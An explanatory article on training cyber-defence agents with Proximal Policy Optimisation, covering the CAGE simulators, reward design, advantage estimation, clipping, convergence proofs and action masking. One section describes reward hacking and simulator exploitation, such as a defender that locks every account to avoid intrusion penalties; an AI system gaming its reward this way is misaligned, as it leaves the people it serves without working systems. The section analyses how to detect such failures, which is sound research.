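# Proximal Policy Optimisation in network defence: training stability, sample cost and reward hacking

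## Network defence as a reinforcement learning problem

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. PPO has become the usual way to train defenders in autonomous cyber defence, a field that tries to build software that can respond to intrusions without waiting for a person. Nearly all of that training happens on simulated networks, where a scripted intruder moves from machine to machine and the defender tries to contain it.

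Production systems already run playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when an alert matches a known signature (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). Reinforcement learning would replace these fixed rules with a learned one. The main argument for doing so is that a program that learns only from interaction does not depend on its designers' assumptions, which attackers often exploit (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

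### The parts of the problem

In this example, the agent is a program that defends a company network of a dozen office computers and servers. In each round it receives an observation, for example a list of the machines that have raised an alert, and picks an action, such as inspecting one machine or rebuilding another from a clean image. It then receives a number called the reward. Here the reward is a penalty for every machine the intruder controls and for every rebuild, since a rebuild interrupts somebody's work. Each round is an environment step, and an episode is a run of steps from a fresh network to a stopping point.

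The policy is the function that gives the probability of each action for what the agent observes. In this field it is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the numbers inside it so that the agent collects more reward over whole episodes. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

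Here r_t is the reward that follows the action at step t, and k counts the steps after that.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Suppose a defender loses 0.1 points for each step an intruder spends on an office computer, and loses 1 point once for rebuilding it. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent never rebuilds anything. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted penalty for an intruder who stays forever is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 point, the same as for the rebuild, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for the intruder rises to 10 points, and rebuilding is clearly better. These figures leave out the chance that the intruder moves on to something more valuable, which is the main reason to act early.

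### What the defender cannot see

A network defender sees alerts rather than the full state of the network, and the same alerts can arise from very different situations. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) models each machine as being in one of five intrusion states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under the attacker's full control ("root" access). The defender has to infer these states from traces, some of which are missing.

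The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. When the agent sees only part of the state, the right model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a rule for how hidden states produce observations. A good defender therefore needs some memory. If an alert on one server stopped ten steps ago, the current observation may not show whether the intruder left or became entrenched. Designers can feed the policy several recent observations at once, or use a recurrent network that carries a summary forward. Many designers do neither. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found 40 that left partial observability wholly or partly unaddressed. Eight of the 40 acknowledged the problem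 but did not fix it.

A policy can't be trained on the company's real network, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and would rebuild working servers for no reason. It would also need a steady supply of real intrusions to learn from. Researchers therefore use a cyber gym, a stand-in network that accepts actions and returns observations and rewards. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated gyms, in which program objects represent the machines and actions change their recorded state, from emulated gyms, which run virtual machines. Simulation takes much less computation per step, which matters because reinforcement learning needs a great many steps, but a simulated machine does only what its programmers specified.

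### CAGE 2

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), an international defence research partnership, runs a series of public contests for autonomous defenders on a simulator called CybORG. The second, CAGE 2, opened in April 2022 and became the field's standard benchmark. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' description of it.

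The network has 13 hosts in three subnets. One subnet has five user machines, another has three enterprise servers and the host the defender works from, and the last has three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps a factory running. The attacker starts every episode with root access on one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine. To advance, the attacker must discover the machines in a subnet, identify the services running on one of them, exploit one of those services, escalate its access to root, and repeat these steps deeper in the network. It can then use Impact, the action that disrupts operations, on the operational server.

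Three scripts control the attacker. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to compromise every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender avoids unnecessary action when there is no attack.

The defender chooses from 145 actions. Sleep and Monitor, which sweeps the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from eleven types of action that can each be applied to any of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely, Remove clears an intruder who has not yet reached root, and Restore rebuilds the host and clears any intruder. The other eight types set up decoy services to waste the attacker's time. Some of the 145 actions are useless because certain decoys cannot work on certain hosts.

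The defender observes a string of 52 bits, four for each host. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page, a copy of the Alan Turing Institute's developer guide to CAGE 2, lists what each host's bits can indicate: no activity, a scan, an exploit detected on the previous turn, an exploit detected earlier, or that the defender has used Remove on the host. The Remove pattern appears whether or not the removal worked. Most exploits have a 95% chance of being detected. The attacker and defender act at the same time, each choosing based on the situation before the step. If the defender rebuilds a machine in the same step as the attacker exploits it, the exploit takes precedence.

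The penalties follow from the organisers' formula and the host values in the guide:

| Event in a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root on a user machine or an ordinary operational host | −0.1 for each |
| Attacker has root on an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 for each |
| Defender uses Restore, on any host | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

The attacker's permanent foothold is exempt. The two descriptions differ on the last row. In the formula, the defender loses 10 points in a step where the attacker carries out Impact, while in the guide on Ecosyste.ms the penalty continues until the defender restores the server. The best possible score is zero in both. The organisers ran every entry for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Over 100 steps, the best defenders averaged about −11 against B-line and −17 against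 Meander.

A defender's score is a poor guide to its strategy. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the top three entries mostly analysed hosts and removed intruders early, while the other two relied on decoys, yet all three had broadly similar results. Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that decoys in this simulator block up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly.

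### CAGE 4 and Yawning Titan

CAGE 4, from 2024, replaces the single defender with a team of five, each guarding its own part of a larger military network. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* documentation, episodes last 500 steps and the number of machines varies between episodes. Analyse takes two steps, Remove three and Restore five, and an agent cannot cancel an action once it has started. Simulated employees, called green agents, work on every host, raise occasional false alarms and sometimes open a phishing email that lets the attacker in. Most penalties now depend on these employees, with the team losing points when one cannot work or reach a service. In some zones, the penalty for a failure can rise from 1 point to 10 during a mission. The simulator also deducts a point for every Restore, a penalty that Rice and colleagues found missing from the documentation's reward tables.

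Yawning Titan, introduced by Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, is a more abstract simulator. It represents the network as a graph of nodes, and the user can change the layout, the permitted actions and the conditions for winning. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a very simple task of this kind. The nodes form a line. The attacker always enters at the same node, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a node and, in one version, place a decoy. The observation contains the map of connections and each node's vulnerability and compromise status. The task bears little resemblance to defending a working network, but its small size makes it much easier to trace an effect to its cause.

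### Why PPO, and how far use has got

PPO is prominent in network defence mostly because of its contest results. It was the most common algorithm among the CAGE 2 entries, and the first six agents in the organisers' results all used it, several with a separate policy for each attacker and a selector to choose between them. Entries built on other learning algorithms typically scored lower. By late 2024, Hammar and colleagues counted more than 30 methods tested on CAGE 2, with the best of the earlier results coming from PPO. PPO is also prominent because it is convenient, since standard software libraries include it and a basic defender takes little work to set up.

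Contest entries differ in more than the algorithm, so a direct comparison is more informative. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN) while extending CAGE 2 with new actions. A DQN estimates how good each action is and takes the best, whereas PPO learns the action probabilities directly. The best of 162 PPO configurations averaged −48.5 and the best of 486 DQN configurations −107.7. But the runs lasted only 150 episodes, and the DQN could draw on at most 300 stored steps, very few for an algorithm that learns by replaying old experience. The result favours PPO for short training runs, but longer runs might give a different result.

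The importance of the algorithm should also not be overstated. The single-policy PPO entries to CAGE 2 scored from about −17 to −54 against B-line over 100 steps, a wider spread than many of the gaps between algorithms. Hammar and colleagues matched or beat the best PPO defender with a tree search that took under 15 seconds and needed no long training phase, although it relied on a network model they had built from the simulator's source code. Hicks and colleagues hold that the harder job is turning a real defence problem into observations, actions and rewards, and that algorithms are not the main bottleneck.

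Reinforcement learning has not reached routine use in network defence. Tholl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents trained in CybORG do not run in operational settings, mainly because the simulator's fixed rules do not match real conditions. In their November 2026 audit, Rice and colleagues said they knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking and simulator exploitation

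A learning algorithm optimises the reward as written, within the simulator as programmed. Either the reward or the simulator can differ from what the designers intended, and the two kinds of error cause different failures.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that fails the reward's intended purpose. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account on the network. If the reward counts only intrusions, this defender scores very well even though the company cannot work. CAGE 2 leaves some room for reward hacking because its formula accounts for employees' lost time only through a flat penalty for Restore, which is the same for an office computer as for the server that runs the factory.

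Simulator exploitation means relying on simulator behaviour that the real system does not share, even if the policy does what its designers wanted. Decoys in CAGE 2 are a possible case. Placing one takes one step and carries no points penalty, while the attacker usually needs at least two steps to discover that it is a decoy. A policy that held the intruder off by continually placing decoys would be a sound defence in CybORG, but it would work on a real network only if decoys took as little time and effort to place there and intruders were as slow to notice them.

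Overfitting differs from both reward hacking and simulator exploitation. An overfitted policy has learned the particulars of its training conditions too closely, as when a defender trained only against B-line does badly against Meander. It still defends the network against B-line, using actions a real defender could take. Testing it against an unfamiliar attacker exposes the weakness. The same test can miss reward hacking, because the faulty reward is also used to score the test, and it can miss simulator exploitation if the new attacker runs in the same simulator. Overfitting and simulator exploitation can overlap, because a scripted attacker's fixed habits are part of the simulator and a policy can memorise them.

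Researchers often report flaws of this kind without showing that any policy took advantage of them, so it helps to grade the evidence. The weakest evidence shows only that a flaw exists. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that CAGE 2 mislabels one of its decoys and that only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a lost host. They thought it likely that such bugs had influenced defenders' strategies. This is plausible, but a policy can train for millions of steps without encountering a particular bug.

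The next grade of evidence is behaviour consistent with exploiting the flaw. For the missing penalty, this would be a record of the defender rebuilding hosts whose loss is penalised and ignoring those whose loss is not. This pattern would suggest exploitation, but the defender might be ignoring those hosts because an attacker cannot use them to reach others.

The strongest grade of evidence is that removing the flaw changes the behaviour. To test this, the experimenter repairs the reward or the simulator and keeps everything else the same. Running the already trained policy in the repaired version shows whether its score depended on the flaw. Training a new policy there shows whether the flaw produced the habit, but only if the experimenter repeats the training with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Two runs of identical code can also end with different habits.

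## How PPO turns recorded episodes into a better policy

PPO trains a defender in rounds. In each round, the current policy runs in the simulator for a set number of steps while the program records what happens. The program then estimates how good each recorded action was and adjusts the policy to make the better actions more likely. It deletes the recording and begins the next round with the adjusted policy.

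The default settings in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the PPO code of a standard software library, give the following round for a single copy of the simulator:

1. The policy collects 2,048 environment steps, which is twenty CAGE 2 episodes of 100 steps and part of another. For every step, the program stores the observation, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave to that action, and the critic's prediction of future reward.
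2. The program estimates an advantage for every step.
3. It shuffles the steps, splits them into 32 minibatches of 64, and makes a small adjustment to the policy and the critic after each minibatch. One pass through all 32 is an epoch, and ten epochs make 320 adjustments.
4. It deletes the 2,048 steps, because they show what the old policy did and the next round needs steps from the new one.

Deleting the data makes PPO expensive in simulated steps, and *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) examines when keeping older samples helps.

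A round can end partway through an episode. Here the recording stops 48 steps into the last episode, so PPO uses the critic's prediction for the penalties still to come, and the next round continues from that point. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a line-by-line reconstruction of OpenAI's code, lists training on whole episodes as a common mistake, since a long episode would fill the memory before any learning happened. OpenAI's code also treats an episode that hits its time limit as over, with no further rewards to predict. This matters in CAGE 2, where episodes stop at a fixed step even if an intruder is still in the network.

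### The policy gradient

The policy network contains many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. With two layers of 64 neurons, the default in OpenAI's code, a network that maps CAGE 2's 52 observation bits to 145 actions has about 17,000 of them. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move each one:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t | s_t)\right]$$

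Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action a_t in the situation s_t. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest. Â_t is the estimated advantage, and Ê_t is an average over the recorded steps. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

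The return could in principle replace the advantage. But no reward in CAGE 2 is above zero, so raw returns would lower the probability of every recorded action, the good ones slightly less than the bad ones. With enough data these differences would favour the better actions, but the estimate would be very noisy. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes much of that noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that using the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible, but the true advantage is unknown, so the program has to estimate it.

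### Estimating the advantage

The simplest estimate compares two predictions made one step apart. The critic's prediction V(s_t) covers all the reward from step t onwards. One step later, the program knows the reward r_t that followed the action and has a new prediction for the rest. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. This estimate has little noise because it depends on chance in only one step, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. The opposite approach is to add up all the discounted rewards observed afterwards and subtract V(s_t). This doesn't rely on the critic's later predictions, but it is noisier because every later chance event affects the sum, such as whether an exploit raised an alert.

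Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time. The blend reduces to a short sum of temporal-difference errors:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ at 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ at 1, the sum equals the actual discounted rewards minus the critic's prediction.

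Suppose a defender faces an intruder with root access on a server, in an episode of three steps. The defender first analyses the server and loses a point because the intruder is still there. It then uses Restore, which costs a point. In the last step it only monitors the network and loses nothing. The critic had predicted a loss of about one point in every step. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, so that γλ is 0.9405, the estimates are:

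| Step | Action | Reward | Critic's value | Temporal-difference error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse | −1 | −3 | −1 + 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.9405 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91 |
| 2 | Restore | −1 | −2 | −1 + 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.9405 × 1.00 ≈ 0.95 |
| 3 | Monitor | 0 | −1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program works backwards from the last step, where the value of the future is zero because the episode is over. The only large prediction error comes in step 3, when the predicted loss does not happen. With λ at 0, nearly all the credit would go to Monitor, which did nothing to remove the intruder, and Restore would get 0.01. With λ at 0.95, much of the credit passes back to earlier steps, so Restore gets 0.95 and Analyse gets 0.91, whether or not Analyse contributed. One episode isn't enough to separate the effects of these two actions, but episodes in which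 the defender analysed the server without rebuilding it would lower the average credit for Analyse.

The critic learns from the same record. Its new target for each step is its old prediction plus the advantage, which gives −2.09, −1.05 and 0. Once the critic has learned that a freshly rebuilt server leads to no further loss, the prediction error appears in step 2, when the Restore happens. The program computes the advantages before it updates the critic. Schulman and colleagues explain that if the critic were updated first and fitted the new data perfectly, the errors would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

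Most implementations then rescale the advantages by subtracting the minibatch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the three steps above were the whole minibatch, their advantages would become about −0.95, −0.10 and 1.05, and the update would make Analyse and Restore less likely. A real minibatch mixes steps from many episodes, so the distortion is usually much smaller, but how the update changes an action's probability still depends on how its advantage compares with the others in the minibatch.

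The discount γ gives the estimate a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at 0.99, while λ sets how much of the estimate comes from recorded events and how much from the critic. At the usual settings, surprises more than about 17 steps ahead have little influence on an action's advantage. On a pole-balancing task, Schulman and colleagues found the best results, averaged over 21 training seeds, with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. Both ranges were slightly higher for a simulated walking robot. A robot that steps badly falls within a second or two, whereas an intruder's foothold may do no damage for a long time, so the best values for a network defender may be different.

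### Why one large step can ruin a policy

The policy gradient is accurate only for the policy that collected the data. It gives a direction for improvement but no safe distance, and after one adjustment the data already come from a slightly different policy. The program can partly correct for this with the probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t | s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t | s_t)}$$

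Here π_old is the policy that collected the data. If π_old chose Restore 25% of the time in some situation and the new policy would choose it 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.6, so a recorded step where Restore was chosen in that situation counts 1.6 times as much. Averaging the ratio times the advantage over all recorded steps gives the surrogate objective, an estimate of how much better the new policy is than π_old.

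The ratio corrects for how often the new policy would take an action in the recorded situations, but not for the new situations the policy would bring about. Suppose the recorded intrusions mostly stayed on office computers, where the penalty for using Restore exceeds the losses it prevents. A large step might then almost eliminate Restore. The new policy would let intruders reach the operational server, a situation that hardly appears in the data, so the surrogate objective would not reflect the harm. The damage can last because the new policy collects the next round's data. If it almost never uses Restore, that data will contain almost no evidence that Restore works.

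Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far the surrogate objective can mislead. They measured the distance between the old and new policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Raising one action's probability from 25% to about 31%, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. If J is the true expected return and L is the surrogate's estimate of it, then

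$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

where A_max is the largest advantage in size and D_KL^max is the largest KL divergence in any situation. An algorithm that always maximised the right-hand side could never make the policy worse, provided it knew the advantages exactly. But the guarantee is extremely cautious. With γ at 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the factor in front of the divergence is 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.01 subtracts 396 points. The best CAGE 2 defenders lose fewer than 20 points in a whole episode.

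Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate objective while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed value, which was 0.01 in all the experiments. To find each step, TRPO uses a quadratic approximation of the limit, calculates the best direction with the conjugate gradient method, and then searches along that direction for a suitable step length. In the tests, simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. A related method with a fixed penalty instead of a limit did well on the two easier tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved the robot forward.

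TRPO is complex because it needs information about the curvature of the KL divergence. It also does not work with networks that include random noise or share layers between the policy and the critic. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out to get similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps.

### The clipped objective

PPO builds the limit into the objective itself:

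$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With ε at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The objective then takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

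Take a recorded Restore that had a probability of 25% under the old policy. Its advantage may be +2 or −2, and after some adjustments its ratio may have risen to 1.6 or fallen to 0.5:

| Advantage | Ratio | New probability of Restore | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Minimum | Gradient from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.6 | 40% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 (clipped) | None |
| +2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 (unclipped) | Raises the probability |
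| −2 | 1.6 | 40% | −3.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 (unclipped) | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 (clipped) | None |

When the clipped product is the smaller one, a small change in the ratio doesn't change the objective, so the step contributes no gradient. This happens when a good Restore has already become much more likely, or a bad one much less likely. The recorded data are not reliable enough to justify moving the policy further in that direction.

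In the other two cases the policy has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all the steps share one network, so an adjustment that suits other steps may also change the probability of this one. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero, so later minibatches can correct the mistake. If the objective used only the clipped product, a good Restore whose probability had halved would have a constant value of 1.6, and the step would provide no gradient to raise that probability again. The minimum also keeps the objective from exceeding the unclipped surrogate, which makes it a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the improvement.

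At the start of a round every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first minibatch. Later, clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the limit, but gradients from other steps can still push it past.

### The full loss and its settings

The program trains the critic along with the policy and usually rewards some randomness as well. The full objective, which it maximises, is

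$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

Software normally minimises a loss, which is the same expression with the signs reversed. The squared term is the critic's error, the gap between its prediction and its target. S is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Entropy is about 4.98 for a policy that picks evenly among CAGE 2's 145 actions and zero for one that always picks the same action. The entropy term discourages the policy from settling on a few actions before it has tried the alternatives.

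The weight c₁ matters mainly when the policy and the critic share layers, because the two objectives then compete over the same parameters. An ICLR Blog Track post found that separate networks did clearly better on simple control tasks.

The 2017 paper used different settings for its simulated robots and for its Atari video games. Stable-Baselines3 keeps most of the robot settings as its defaults:

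| Setting | What it controls | 2017 robot tests | 2017 Atari tests | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per round | How much new experience each round uses | 2,048 | 128 in each of 8 copies | 2,048 in each copy |
| Minibatch size | How many steps the program averages for one adjustment | 64 | 256 | 64 |
| Epochs | How many times it reuses each step | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Learning rate | The size of each adjustment | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling to 0 | 0.0003 |
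| Discount γ | How far ahead rewards count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GAE factor λ | How much the advantage relies on recorded events | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip limit ε | How far a ratio can move before its gradient may stop | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 | 0.2 |
| Critic weight c₁ | The critic's share of the loss | Not needed (separate networks) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy weight c₂ | The reward for randomness | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

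The Atari settings make 12 adjustments per round and the robot settings make 320, so the policy has far more opportunity to drift from the data under the robot settings. The 2,048 steps in the robot settings cover only about four CAGE 4 episodes, so a round may include very few examples of a rare event such as an attack on a critical server. A defender trained with the Stable-Baselines3 defaults gets no entropy bonus.

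The library has two further safeguards. One shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5, which limits the effect of a single unusual minibatch. The other, which is off by default, works much like TRPO's limit and ends the round's updates early if the estimated KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times a chosen target.

### The 2017 tests

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained each version of the objective for one million steps per task with three seeds, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one it started from.

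The collapse without any limit is strong evidence that policy changes must be restrained when a program makes many updates on the same data. The evidence that clipping works better than a KL penalty is weaker, because changing ε alone moved the score by 0.12, more than the gap between the best clipped version and the best penalty version.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated method that replays old experience. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learning, in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, which reflect final performance, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

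In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from many small additions to its code that had little to do with clipping, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. According to ICLR Blog Track, the clipped objective performed about as well as TRPO's when they kept these details the same. The clipped objective still takes much less computation, which is a good practical reason to use it.

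### PPO as a policy gradient with reused data

PPO's justification comes from TRPO, but TRPO's guarantee does not carry over to clipping. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (February 2026) set aside the connection to TRPO in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* and analysed PPO as an ordinary policy gradient method that reuses its samples in an organised way.

In principle, the program could use old data to compute the exact gradient for a changed policy. It would have to multiply together the probability ratios of every step up to the one in question, and these products can quickly become extreme. If each ratio in a 100-step episode were 1.1, the last step would be weighted by almost 14,000. The program would also need the advantages of the changed policy, which the old recordings can't supply. PPO keeps only the current step's ratio, ignores steps whose ratio has gone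 too far, and continues to use the old policy's advantages.

Each shortcut introduces an error once the new policy differs from the old one. At the start of a round the two are the same, so the first adjustment is a normal policy gradient step. Döring and colleagues proved that the error afterwards is at most a constant R times the distance between the current θ and the θ that collected the data. The remaining adjustments in a round need no new simulation and are useful at first, but they become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

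This gives a precise account of the trade-off. In a simplified setting with no sampling noise, let C be the number of rounds, K the number of adjustments per round and η the learning rate. As long as η is small enough, the smallest squared gradient reached during training satisfies

$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2$$

where Δ₀ is the gap between the starting policy and the best possible return, and G is another constant of the problem. More adjustments per round shrink the first term, which reflects how far training still has to go. They increase the second, which comes from the outdated data. With one adjustment per round the second term disappears and the result is ordinary gradient ascent. Reuse helps most when the learning rate is much smaller than it could safely be, since several small steps then cover the distance that one cautious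 step could not. If the learning rate is already ideal, extra steps may do harm.

A second theorem covers a version of the algorithm closer to the one people run, with sampled data, shuffled minibatches and several epochs. It adds a term for sampling noise, which shrinks as the recording gets longer, and a term for systematic errors in the advantages, which doesn't shrink with further training. The second term is a concern in network defence because a critic that receives only alerts can't always tell a clean network from a quietly compromised one. The theorem also assumes that the policy observes the full state.

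The theorem guarantees only that training gets close to a point where small changes to the policy no longer help much, and that point may be far from the best policy. It also assumes that good and bad actions are clipped in the same way, unlike in the standard objective, and its constants are too large to help in choosing actual settings. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) proves global convergence, which is a stronger result, but only for a simplified variant called PPO-Lite and a finite set of possible policies.

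Döring and colleagues also found a flaw in how PPO calculates advantages near the end of an episode. GAE is meant to spread its weight across estimates that cover different numbers of steps. Near the end, there are too few steps left for the longer estimates, and the standard formula gives all their weight to the longest available one. In the three-step example above, the estimate for Analyse puts 90% of its weight on the full three-step outcome and about 5% on each of the shorter ones. This makes the result more sensitive to luck than you would expect with λ = 0.95.

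Their correction redistributes the weight among the estimates that exist. In the example, it would lower the advantage of Analyse from 0.91 to 0.34 and that of Restore from 0.95 to 0.49, while Monitor would stay at 1.00. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a version that accounted for when each episode actually ended learned substantially faster over 20 seeds. The last few actions decide whether the spacecraft crashes, so better estimates near the end are especially valuable. The gain may be smaller in CAGE 2, where the episode stops at a fixed step and the last few actions usually matter no more than the others. The correction also relies more on the critic, so it could make the estimates worse if the critic is poor.

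## Fitting PPO to a defender's actions, observations and teams

Basic PPO takes fixed-length observations and chooses from a fixed list of actions. It treats every action as available at every step, keeps no record of earlier observations and trains a single agent. On a real network, some actions are impossible at a given moment, old alerts disappear from the current observation, machines join and leave, and one defender may not be enough. Most adaptations keep the clipped update and change the policy's inputs, its outputs or the number of policies.

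### Masking impossible actions

A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose four actions all score 1, so each has a probability of 25%, and the third is currently impossible. Invalid-action masking replaces the third score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the other three actions get 33% each and the policy never samples the third. The simulator or a set of handwritten rules supplies the mask at every step as an extra input of ones and zeros.

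The example comes from *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), which also shows how masking affects learning. If the policy takes the first action and gets a return of 1, the ordinary gradient is 0.75 for that action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. With the mask, it is 0.67 for the first action, −0.33 for each of the two valid alternatives and zero for the impossible one. The paper proves that this is still a correct policy gradient, provided the update also uses the masked probabilities. When Huang and Ontañón applied the mask only to sampling, the KL divergence between successive policies rose sharply.

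The usual alternative is to let the agent try impossible actions and penalise it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared this with masking, using PPO in a simple strategy game. On the smallest map, one in eight random choices of unit was valid, and on the largest only one in 288. Masked agents reached the target of 40 points on all four maps, while penalised agents reached it only on the smallest, and only with a well-chosen penalty. On the other maps, penalised agents averaged at most 1 point.

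Masking also helps in cyber defence. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, trained PPO to protect a simulated ship's propulsion and cooling controls. In the hardest version, a quarter of the defender's actions failed and many alerts were late, missing or false. Plain PPO averaged −2.791 after 2.5 million steps. With masking, it reached −0.743 in under a million steps. A handwritten defender scored −1.895. Combining masking with a curriculum that started on an easier version of the task gave the best result, 0.137.

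A policy trained with a mask never learns to avoid the masked actions, so it still needs the mask after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest.

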